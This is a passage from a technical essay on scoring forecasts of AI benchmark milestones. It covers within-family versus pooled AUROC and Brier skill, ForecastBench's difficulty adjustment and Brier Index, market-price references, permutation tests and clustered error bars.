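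Bulut then rebuilt one such predictor, which reads a model's internal activations after only four tokens (short pieces of text) of its answer. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the AUROC averaged 0.496 (confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). A later check found a clear signal in three problems where failures were rare. In two of these, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The average can therefore be near 0.5 even when a predictor has real skill in a few families.

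Within a family, a leave-one-out base rate is always lower for successes than for failures. Bulut points out that its within-family AUROC is therefore 0, not 0.5. In the running example, using leave-one-out rates would lower the pooled AUROC of the family base rates from 0.90 to 0.83. Giving every question in a family the same rate keeps the within-family AUROC at a neutral 0.5.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop across four models. The team sampled 32 answers to each question and trained predictors on the models' internal activations 15% of the way through an answer. When they compared only answers to the same question, average AUROCs fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K (school mathematics), from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH (harder mathematics) and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a set of logic puzzles.

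A predictor can score low within questions even when a different predictor could tell successful answers from failed ones. He and colleagues trained a new predictor to compare successful and failed answers to the same question, and it scored between 0.61 and 0.94 within questions. Part of the improvement probably came from timing, because the new predictor used activations near the end of the answer.

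The same pattern appears in a simpler signal, how certain a model is of each token it chooses. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of certainty on five models. On every model, all four measures were better at identifying questions the model would often answer correctly than at picking out the correct ones among its answers to a single question. The size of the difference varied widely.

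### What carries over to milestones

These studies predict whether a system succeeds at a task, while milestone forecasts predict whether any system will reach a benchmark score by a date. The decomposition applies to both, and in both a high pooled AUROC is compatible with no skill within families. The studies' numbers don't apply to milestone forecasts, because an evaluator would usually have a few families instead of thousands. Same-family pairs would then have much more weight (14% in the running example).

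Questions in a milestone family concern different benchmarks or thresholds, so a good forecaster may know which is more likely to resolve yes. When one model attempts the same task twice, however, nothing known before the start distinguishes the runs, so a forecast made at that point can't do better than an AUROC of 0.5 within the task. Within-task AUROCs near 0.5 for agents are therefore no reason to expect the same within milestone families. Each milestone question resolves only once, so the evaluator needs several questions per family to measure skill within the family.

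Whether skill counts as within or between families also depends on how the questions are grouped. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict their own success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Most models ranked the tasks better than chance. All of this skill lies between families if each task is its own family, and within a family if the whole benchmark is one. The grouping should depend on what forecasters could have known without any insight of their own.

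### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were also overconfident, which AUROC can't detect. If every forecast in a set were below 50%, doubling them all would leave AUROC unchanged. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that measures such errors separately from the ability to tell questions apart.

The evaluator first groups the questions by forecast. If group j has nⱼ questions, a forecast of fⱼ and an observed frequency of oⱼ, then

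BS = Σ (nⱼ/N)(fⱼ − oⱼ)² − Σ (nⱼ/N)(oⱼ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how much outcomes differ between groups that received different forecasts. Higher resolution improves the score. Waghmare and Ziegel describe resolution as the improvement over climatology that the forecasts would achieve after perfect recalibration. The last term is uncertainty, the Brier score of the pooled reference.

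The example's forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0037 and a resolution of 0.1276, while the uncertainty is 0.2139. Together these give the Brier score of 0.09. Resolution looks high, but it includes differences between families. If the evaluator groups questions by family as well as by forecast, resolution splits in two:

resolution = Σ wₖ(pₖ − p)² + Σ (nₖⱼ/N)(oₖⱼ − pₖ)²,

where wₖ is the share of questions in family k, pₖ is its base rate, and nₖⱼ and oₖⱼ describe the questions in that family with forecast j. The between-family part is 0.1174 and the within-family part is 0.0102, so 92% of the forecaster's resolution comes from differences between families.

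When an evaluation pools different kinds of task, a forecaster can gain resolution by recognising that some kinds are harder. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the Murphy decomposition to judge how well language models' ratings of their own work predict failure on 38 tasks in eight domains. It also calculates AUROC separately for each domain. Effort ratings still ranked first most often, so this result doesn't depend on pooling the domains.

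The between-family part of resolution doesn't depend on the forecasts at all. Someone who states 31% on every question also gets 0.1174 when the evaluator groups by family, along with a calibration error of the same size that cancels it. To find out who actually used the differences between families, the evaluator can calculate the average forecast in each family, f̄ₖ, and split the pooled skill score itself:

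between-family part = Σ wₖ[(pₖ − p)² − (f̄ₖ − pₖ)²] / [p(1 − p)]

within-family part = Σ wₖ[2 covₖ(f, y) − varₖ(f)] / [p(1 − p)].

The between-family part starts with the variance of the base rates and subtracts the forecaster's errors in estimating them. In the within-family part, the covariance is high when forecasts are higher for questions that resolved yes, and the variance is a penalty for spreading forecasts out. The two parts add up to the pooled skill score:

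| Forecasts | Between families | Within families | Pooled skill score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 31% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Family base rates only | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| The example's forecaster | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Perfect forecasts | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The forecaster achieved almost all of the possible skill between families and about a tenth of the possible skill within them. The stratified skill score is slightly lower than a tenth, at 0.07, because it also counts errors in the average forecast for each family, mainly the 80% for A and the 10% for C.

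Splitting the skill score this way also avoids the need to group similar forecasts. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) argues that a decomposition should remain informative when no two forecasts are the same. Grouping by exact forecast is uninformative in that case. If all 200 forecasts differ, each group contains one question, so resolution equals uncertainty and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score. Evaluators can group forecasts into ranges instead, but the result then depends on the ranges they choose.

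*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that any strictly proper score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the running example, forecasting each family's base rate instead of the overall rate improves the logarithmic score by 0.428 bits per question, which is the between-family resolution.

### When knowing base rates is a skill

A forecaster who stated 80% in family A and 10% in family C gave useful and fairly accurate information, so giving no credit for it may seem unfair. Giving none is consistent with the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, whose examples of unskilled references include climatology. The group does attribute skill purely to the "smarts" of the forecasting system, and working out how often AI systems reach hard thresholds can take intelligence.

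Hamill and Juras imagine islands whose inhabitants already know the climate, so a forecast that repeats it tells them nothing. This argument depends on a stable record that everyone can consult. A new type of AI benchmark may have no such record, and an old record may have become misleading.

The agent studies show how hard it can be to estimate difficulty without a history. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from only a coding problem's description and the name of its software project, the pooled AUROC was 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench, both far below the difficulty oracle's scores. A forecaster who reached a pooled AUROC of 0.9 on unfamiliar tasks would show considerable skill, even if their AUROC within each task were exactly 0.5.

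Even when past results are available, they may not apply. Two models' success rates in the study were strongly correlated across the same 500 tasks (0.86), so results from one were a good guide to the other. But when the team used SWE-agent results to decide which SWE-rebench tasks to attempt, the agent solved fewer tasks within a fixed budget than when it started with no information about success rates (46.1 against 52.5).

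An evaluator can allow for this by using the base rates that a well-informed person could have found on the forecast date. Suppose earlier questions suggested rates of 70% for family A, 50% for B and 15% for C, while the actual rates were 90%, 50% and 5%. Using the earlier rates raises the reference's Brier score from 0.0965 to 0.1105 and the skill of the forecaster in the example from 0.07 to 0.19. About half of the forecaster's improvement over this reference comes from anticipating how the base rates would change, and the rest from distinguishing questions within B. Both deserve credit, because neither was available from the public record.

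Someone who has to decide which kinds of milestone to prepare for needs good estimates of the family base rates, whether or not the forecaster deserves credit for them. In one of the agent experiments, a policy that chose tasks by their estimated success rates and token use solved 162 of them with a budget of 2 million tokens, compared with 53 when it gave every task an equal turn. Some of the gain came from knowing each task's average token use in advance. Zhou and colleagues used a model's certainty early in its answers as a sign of a question's difficulty, to decide how many answers to generate, and its certainty near the end to weight the votes between them. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking a majority vote, this cut the number of tokens by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%.

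The same information helps little in deciding whether to stop a run that has already started. In simulations on one set of coding tasks, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Similarly, once a user has chosen a family of milestones, knowing that another family has a higher base rate doesn't help them choose between questions in the chosen one.

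A forecaster who repeats public base rates deserves no credit for skill, even if users find the rates valuable, because users could have obtained them without the forecaster. If the rates were hard to find or compile, collecting them is useful work, but the evaluator can reward that work separately and still use the rates as the reference forecast.

Evaluators should therefore report the between-family and within-family parts of the skill score separately, along with the base rates that were public on the forecast date. Readers can use the between-family part to choose between families, or ignore it if they already know the base rates. For AUROC, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend reporting the within-task value and the share of same-task pairs alongside the pooled figure.

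## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The scores described so far compare forecasts on one fixed set of questions. But forecasters often choose which questions to answer, and AI models released a year apart face different open questions, so their average Brier scores depend on the questions they answered as well as on their accuracy.

In the running example, a forecaster who answered only family C and always stated 5% would score 0.0475. Another who answered only family B, and did as well on it as the example's forecaster, would score 0.20. The first would look about four times better, although only the second has any skill within the family they answered.

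*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows how strongly an average Brier score encourages people to choose easy questions. Suppose a forecaster has an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8. Any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% has an expected score above 0.16, even for someone who knows that probability exactly, so the forecaster can expect a better average by skipping it. A forecast between 40% and 60% will certainly worsen the average, because even the more favourable outcome gives a squared error above 0.16.

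Brier scores usually vary much more between questions than between forecasters. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compares seven language models, questions account for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and models for 0.5%. The 0.5% is uncertain because there are so few models. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the share due to question difficulty at 62% on another set of questions. A small difference in the mix of questions can therefore outweigh a real difference in the forecasters' accuracy.

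A stratified skill score removes only part of the problem, because questions within a family also differ in difficulty and a forecaster can still pick the easiest ones. Most corrections in use therefore estimate each question's difficulty from how well other forecasters, or a market, did on it.

### Standardising within each question

Users of Good Judgment Open choose their own questions, so Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, standardised Brier scores before ranking forecasters. They subtracted each question's mean score from each forecaster's score on it, then divided by the question's standard deviation. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses standardised scores to compare groups of forecasters who had different tools, across 398 questions.

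Subtracting the mean removes the advantage of an easy question, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Suppose a large crowd splits evenly between forecasts of 4%, 5% and 6%, and the question resolves no. A forecast of 4% gets a standardised score of −1.18, where lower is better. If the crowd splits evenly between 30%, 50% and 70% on another question that resolves yes, a forecast of 70% gets −1.14. Being one percentage point below the typical forecast on the first question therefore gives a slightly better score than being 20 points above it on the second.

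The division also rewards misreporting, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. On the first question it is 0.0008 if the answer is no and 0.0155 if the answer is yes, so the same squared error counts 19 times as much when the answer is no. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% gets the best expected standardised score by stating about 0.3%.

Subtraction alone doesn't create this incentive, as long as the forecaster's own answer doesn't affect the amount subtracted. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each from a different person. Because these forecasts are recent, someone who answers late gets little credit for news that everyone else has already seen.

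### Metaculus peer scores

Metaculus subtracts logarithmic scores. Its *Scores FAQ* defines a peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and those of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Higher scores are better. If three people forecast 80%, 50% and 20% and the answer is yes, their peer scores are about 93, 22 and −115. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

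Metaculus considers the peer score a natural way to compare people who may not answer the same questions, because it compensates for difficulty. But the score also depends on who else answers. In their analysis of Metaculus's early 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, Wilson and Bash report that a bot based on GPT-4o came 4th in the third quarter of 2024, 17th in the fourth quarter, and 44th out of 45 in the first quarter of 2025. They treat this as weak evidence that the other bots improved. A peer score of 10 in the third quarter of 2024 may therefore represent less skill than the same score in early 2025.

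Averaging peer scores would also reward forecasters for answering only the questions on which the others seemed badly wrong. Metaculus instead ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores and gives zero for unanswered questions, so entrants gain from answering any question on which they expect to beat the others. But the sum depends on participation as well as accuracy. In the early 2025 tournament, some bots had averages high enough for the top five but had answered too few questions to place there.

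To compare bots with professional forecasters, Wilson and Bash used only the 96 valid questions that both groups had answered. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −17.7, so the professionals were more accurate. This method requires no estimate of question difficulty, but it left out more than three-quarters of the 424 questions in the bot tournament.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

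Sometimes forecasters have no questions in common. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives language models 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction platforms such as Manifold and Metaculus, and half are "dataset questions", which ask how a published statistic or record will change. The benchmark originally used ordinary Brier scores, but *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) explains that these don't work when forecasters answer different questions.

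ForecastBench now uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = forecaster's mean Brier score − mean difficulty of the questions answered + mean difficulty of all questions.

Difficulty is roughly the Brier score that a typical forecaster, or the market, gets on a question. Suppose X answers mostly questions about rare events and Y answers questions that could go either way:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Difficulty of own questions | Mean difficulty | Adjusted score |
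|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.1575 | 0.1525 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.1575 | 0.0975 |

X has the better raw score, but Y has the better adjusted score because Y's raw score was 0.060 below the difficulty of its questions, while X's was only 0.005 below. Adding the mean difficulty, which is the same for everyone, returns the results to the usual range of Brier scores without changing their order.

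Perfect forecasts would have given X a raw score of zero and an adjusted score of 0.1025, still worse than Y's adjusted score. The adjustment measures absolute improvement, so, like an average Brier score, it gives little weight to skill on rare events.

### Why forecasters must overlap

For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and an error:

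BSᵢq = aᵢ + d_q + eᵢq.

Here aᵢ is how much forecaster i's scores tend to differ from everyone else's, and d_q is the difficulty of question q. Fitting the model means finding the values of a and d that minimize the sum of squared errors.

If X and Y were the only forecasters and shared no questions, the model couldn't separate question difficulty from forecaster skill. Y's higher Brier score would fit perfectly with either harder questions or worse forecasting. A third forecaster, Z, who answered both sets can distinguish the two. Suppose Z scored 0.060 on X's questions and 0.265 on Y's. X beat Z by 0.010 and Y beat Z by 0.065, so Y is 0.055 ahead of X, the same gap as in the table.

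This reasoning assumes that Z is equally good at both kinds of question. If Z is unusually weak at questions that could go either way, the model attributes part of that weakness to question difficulty and overrates Y. Having many forecasters who answered both sets reduces the problem unless they share the weakness. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a more flexible approach from educational testing. It estimates each person's expertise together with each event's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the event separates better forecasters from worse ones.

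A market price can provide a measure of a question's difficulty even if no two forecasters answered the same question. If the price implies a probability m and the outcome is y, the difficulty is (m − y)². Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, found that ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses this method for market questions, with the price on the day forecasts are due.

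According to Dominus, the institute also tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. How well these results apply to real forecasters depends on how closely the simulated ones resembled them.

Another solution is to give later models old questions. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked every model the same 287 questions as if it were July 1, 2026, and screened search results for later information. This works only for models whose training data ends before that date. The models still did not all answer the same questions, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some, mostly about politics.

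### Difficulty is not a base rate

An evaluator can set a base rate before a question resolves, but ForecastBench's measure of difficulty depends on the outcome. Suppose a market gives two milestones a 5% chance each, and only one happens. The difficulty is 0.9025 for the milestone that happened and 0.0025 for the other, although the two questions looked equally hard in advance.

Measuring a question's difficulty by the market's squared error helps when comparing forecasters because it cancels luck. If the market stated 5% on two milestones, anyone who also stated 5% on both has the same error as the market, whatever happened. But this measure shouldn't decide which family a question belongs to, because the "hard" family would consist largely of surprises, and forecasters who were merely more cautious than the market would seem to excel at it. Stating 10% instead of 5% lowers the squared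 error from 0.9025 to 0.81 on a milestone that happened and raises it only from 0.0025 to 0.01 on one that didn't.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions into easy, medium and hard groups by how uncertain the average forecast is, regardless of the outcome. An average forecast of 50% gives the maximum uncertainty of 1, and 5% gives 0.29. To compare forecasters within a group, it subtracts the mean Brier score on each question from each forecaster's score.

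Difficulty adjustment also can't show whether anyone is better than climatology. Suppose three forecasters answer all 120 questions in family C, one always stating 10%, another 15% and the third 20%. Their Brier scores are 0.0500, 0.0575 and 0.0700. The first forecaster ranks first, 0.009 better than the average of the three, but always forecasting the family base rate would score 0.0475, which is better than all three. Difficulty adjustment misses this because any error the forecasters share becomes part of the estimated difficulty. Peer scores have the same limitation. The evaluator can solve this by including the family base rates as another forecaster.

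### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score).

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and a constant 50% forecast gets 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced it because people find squared probabilities hard to interpret. A forecaster with an index of 70 has the same Brier score as someone who gives 70% to everything that happens and 30% to everything that doesn't. An index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

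The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the mean Brier score because it is a function of that mean alone. For the same reason, it can't correct for base rates. In the running example:

| Forecast | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 50.0 |
| Always 31% | 0.2139 | 53.8 |
| Family base rates only | 0.0965 | 68.9 |
| The example's forecaster | 0.0900 | 70.0 |

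The forecaster scores 20 points higher than a constant forecast of 50% would, but forecasting each family's base rate would account for 18.9 of those points. Someone who answered only family C questions and always stated 5% would have an index of 78.2.

Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper but later corrected the claim. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% gets the best expected index by stating 0%. The incentive to misreport almost disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

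### The market price as a stricter reference

A market price is usually harder to beat than a base rate because it can include what traders know about the particular question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, score AI agents on Polymarket questions with

Alpha Score = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score.

If the market price is 60%, an agent states 80% and the answer is yes, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the price always scores zero. An agent that knows only the family base rates will usually score below zero if traders know those rates too. The score is strictly proper because the agent's forecast doesn't affect the market's score. The difference between a good agent and the market is likely to be small, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts to reliably detect an advantage of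 0.02.

A market is a strict reference only if its prices are accurate. If traders in a quiet market price every hard threshold at 15% and only 5% resolve yes, a forecaster who always states 5% outscores the market by 0.01 per question just from knowing the base rate. Evaluators should check market prices against family base rates before relying on them.

The date of the market price also matters. ForecastBench's questions include a price from ten days before forecasts are due, but the difficulty adjustment uses the price on the due date. Dominus found that the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so a model that copies the price it received scores slightly worse than the due-date price.

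### AI models and superforecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over a constant 50% forecast, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. These percentages are skill scores with the 50% forecast as the reference, so they include any credit for knowing base rates.

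GPT-4.5 was also given the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Staying this close to the prices was enough to make it the best language model on market questions, although a forecaster who only copies prices adds no new information.

GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, so Bastani and colleagues had to link the two through models released in between.

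In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions. The institute cautioned that the comparison relied on the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts and a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

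Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single date. According to Dominus, it also cited GPT-4.5's correlation with market prices as a sign that models may be starting from those prices and adjusting them rather than forecasting independently. The first objection matters for scoring because the comparison is only as reliable as the adjustment for question difficulty. The second matters less on market questions, because copying the market earns only the market's own score and superforecasters saw the prices too.

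Subtracting the market's error is fair to forecasters who answered different questions only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on all kinds of question. Dominus tested this by grouping forecasts by market price, which avoids using the outcome, and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The gap between the extreme groups was 0.035 for the average forecaster but only 0.013 for the strongest. Allowing for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006, so the mix does not explain their result.

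On the 57 resolved market questions they answered, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, which gives them a skill score of 0.17 against the market price. Cassi's average advantage over the market was slightly larger, at 0.0220 compared with the superforecasters' 0.0173. But after allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus found that no entry clearly beat the market and 442 of 527 did worse.

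The published index is an unreliable measure of such differences over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. The mean difficulty of all market questions had risen by 37%, and the adjustment adds that mean back before calculating the index. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 index points, even though the difference in Brier scores stayed at 0.0173.

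Parity with superforecasters also doesn't show how much either group improves on base rates. Kevin Murphy compared four AI agents with a reference forecast on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The reference used market prices for market questions and, for dataset questions, the base rate for each source and type of question. His own agent, BLF, had an overall Brier Index of 73.3, compared with 69.9 for the reference, and was the only agent to beat the reference overall by a statistically significant margin.

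On dataset questions, where the reference is close to a stratified one, BLF had an index of 62.7 and the base rates had 58.3. Converting both indices back to Brier scores gives BLF a skill of about 0.20. Grok 4.20 also beat the base rates on these questions. Foresight-32B, another top agent on the leaderboard, scored slightly below the base rates.

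## Testing the score and putting error bars on it

Foresight-32B's small shortfall against the base rates could reflect worse forecasting, a few unlucky questions or a mistake in the code. An evaluator can catch most coding mistakes by scoring forecasts whose skill is known in advance. Allowing for luck is harder, because milestone questions that share a benchmark or a model release tend to resolve together.

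### Scoring null forecasts

A null forecast is one built to contain no skill. Hamill and Juras close their paper by advising evaluators to confirm that climatology scores zero before they use any measure. Three null forecasts are useful for milestone questions: the overall base rate, the family base rates, and the real forecasts shuffled at random within each family. In the running example, they should return these values:

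| Forecast | Pooled skill score | Stratified skill score | Averaged family skill, weighted by questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall base rate (31%) | 0.00 | −1.22 | −1.66 |
| Family base rates | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Real forecasts shuffled within families, average | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Real forecasts | 0.58 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Forecasting the overall base rate on every question must give a pooled skill of exactly zero. A value of 0.14 would mean the code uses a constant 50% as its reference. Other nonzero values often arise because the forecast and reference Brier scores cover different questions, for instance if someone removed annulled questions from only one of them.

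The family base rates must score zero on both corrected measures. If their stratified score is 0.55, the code is still using the overall rate. If their stratified score is 0.04, the reference probably leaves out each question's own outcome, which makes the reference slightly too easy to beat. Their pooled score of 0.55 is correct because it equals the between-family share V.

Shuffled forecasts should score below zero on the corrected measures. They no longer contain information about individual questions, but they keep the forecaster's errors in the family averages and the spread of the forecasts, both of which cost points. Their expected stratified score is

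−Σ wₖ[(f̄ₖ − pₖ)² + varₖ(f)] / Σ wₖpₖ(1 − pₖ),

where wₖ is family k's share of the questions, pₖ its base rate, and f̄ₖ and varₖ(f) the mean and variance of its forecasts. An average near −2.15 in the example would mean that the code had shuffled forecasts across the whole pool.

None of these checks can detect families that someone chose after seeing the outcomes. The base rates of such families also score zero.

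### A permutation test

Repeating the shuffle many times shows how often chance alone would produce a score as good as the real one. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, describes the method for weather forecasts. For milestones, it needs one extra restriction, in the second step:

1. Calculate the skill score of the real forecasts.
2. Reassign the forecasts to questions at random, but only within each family.
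3. Calculate the skill score again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a few thousand times.
5. Find the share of shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one. This is the p-value.

In the running example, shuffling changes nothing in families A and C, because every forecast within each family is the same. In B, the forecaster stated 70% on 21 questions, and 15 of them resolved yes. Random shuffling would put an average of 10.5 yes outcomes among those 21 questions, and would put 15 or more there about 0.5% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.005, assuming that the questions are independent.

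Shuffling within families doesn't change the denominator of either the pooled or the stratified score, so both scores have the same p-value. The test therefore works even if the published score used the wrong reference.

Shuffling forecasts across the whole pool would again reward someone who knew only the family base rates. Their score would look highly significant because the shuffle would assign 90% forecasts to hard thresholds and 5% forecasts to easy ones. Mason warns that ignoring climatology when resampling makes the shuffled scores unrealistically bad and the p-value too low.

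A small p-value also doesn't show that forecasts beat the base rate. In Mason's example, one forecaster states 10% and 90% on two cases and another states 20% and 80%. The first has the better Brier score, but both have the same p-value, because the test doesn't measure calibration. If the forecaster in the running example had stated 99% and 1% in family B instead of 70% and 30%, the p-value would still be 0.005, but the skill in B would drop from 0.20 to −0.08.

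Large samples can make poor forecasts look impressive too. Mason gives rounded figures for a famous set of about 2,800 tornado forecasts, with 50 tornadoes and 100 warnings, 30 of which were correct. The chance of doing that well by guessing is about 1 in 10³². Yet the forecasts were wrong 90 times, while always forecasting no tornado would have been wrong only 50 times. Mason therefore prefers confidence intervals, which show how large the skill might be.

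In the running example, the squared error of the family base rate exceeds the forecaster's by an average of 0.0065 per question, with a standard error of 0.0063 if the questions are independent. Dividing the 95% interval for this average by the reference's Brier score of 0.0965 gives an interval of about −0.06 to 0.20 for the stratified skill score. The forecaster almost certainly ranks questions in family B better than chance, but may be no better overall than the family base rates.

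### Why milestones resolve together

Thresholds on one benchmark are nested, so a single score determines the outcome for all of them. If scores reach the lower of two thresholds on half of all benchmarks and the higher one on 30%, the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.65.

Model releases link the outcomes of questions about different benchmarks. A strong new model can raise the best scores in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same week, and a delayed release can leave all of them below their thresholds. A forecaster who expected the release will then be right or wrong on many questions depending on whether it arrived on time.

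The error bars depend on how the differences in squared error are correlated across questions. A forecaster who states the base rate on every question has a difference of zero each time, however strongly the outcomes are related. But someone who is optimistic about a benchmark usually forecasts above the base rate at several of its thresholds, and then gains or loses on all of them together.

Dependence between outcomes can also change the reference forecast. If an evaluator asks about the same benchmark every quarter, the last outcome may help predict the next. In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert require rain forecasters to beat the best simple forecast that uses the previous day's weather. In their Oklahoma City data, it rained on 27% of days after rainy days and 19% of days after dry ones. Accounting for this weak dependence changed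 one forecaster's p-value only from 0.006 to 0.009.

### The effective number of questions

Suppose an evaluation has N questions in clusters of m, such as m questions on each benchmark. Let σ² be the variance of each question's result and ρ the correlation between two results in the same cluster. Each question then has m − 1 partners with which it shares a covariance of ρσ², so the variance of the average is

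(σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect, which comes from survey sampling. Dividing N by it gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision. With ten questions on each of 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 questions are equivalent to about 200/5.5 = 36 independent ones. The standard error is √5.5, or about 2.3, times as large as with 200 independent questions. In the running example, this would widen the interval for the stratified skill score to between −0.23 and 0.37.

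Writing more questions about the same benchmarks barely raises the effective number of questions. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that number never exceeds 40, even with hundreds of thresholds on each benchmark. Spreading the original 200 questions over 40 benchmarks would raise it to 67.

Unequal clusters reduce the effective number of questions further. The formula still works as an approximation if you replace m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N. If one benchmark has 105 of the 200 questions and 19 others have five each, the effective number falls to about 7.

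The correlation is hard to guess. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it for AI models' results on two benchmarks. It was 0.74 for variants of the same school mathematics problem but only 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. With 100 mathematics problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. Neither correlation applies to milestone forecasts, so an evaluator should estimate one from earlier milestone questions if possible.

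Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that needs no separate estimate of the correlation. Applied to the differences in squared error, dᵢ, it is

SE = (1/N) √[Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (dᵢ − d̄))²].

If results within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up before squaring, and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that it was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

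Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 Metaculus questions. By the same formula, the average of three such errors varies about as much as the average of 1.2 independent errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because the models are forecasting the same outcomes. Even two people who each give one fixed probability for every question have perfectly correlated errors, though their probabilities differ. Still, three models that beat the base rates on the same questions are not three separate confirmations.

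### Resampling whole benchmarks or releases

A bootstrap estimates the error bars by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. Spiro draws individual questions, which is reasonable only when the questions are roughly independent. For milestones, the evaluator can instead draw whole benchmarks. With 20 benchmarks, each new sample consists of 20 draws, so some benchmarks appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw adds all of that benchmark's questions to the sample, even if they belong to different families.

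The evaluator then recalculates the score, including any base rates that came from the evaluation sample, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. To compare two forecasters, the evaluator should use the same draws for both and find the interval for the difference between their scores. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way. It also treats a language model's repeated answers to one forecasting question as a cluster.

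Resampling by model release is harder because no release settles a question that resolves "no", so such questions can't be assigned to a release. Evaluators can instead group questions by the period in which their deadlines fall, such as a quarter. This also captures quarters in which no strong model appeared, although questions with long horizons still overlap several periods. If clustering by period gives a much wider interval than clustering by benchmark, evaluators should report the wider one.

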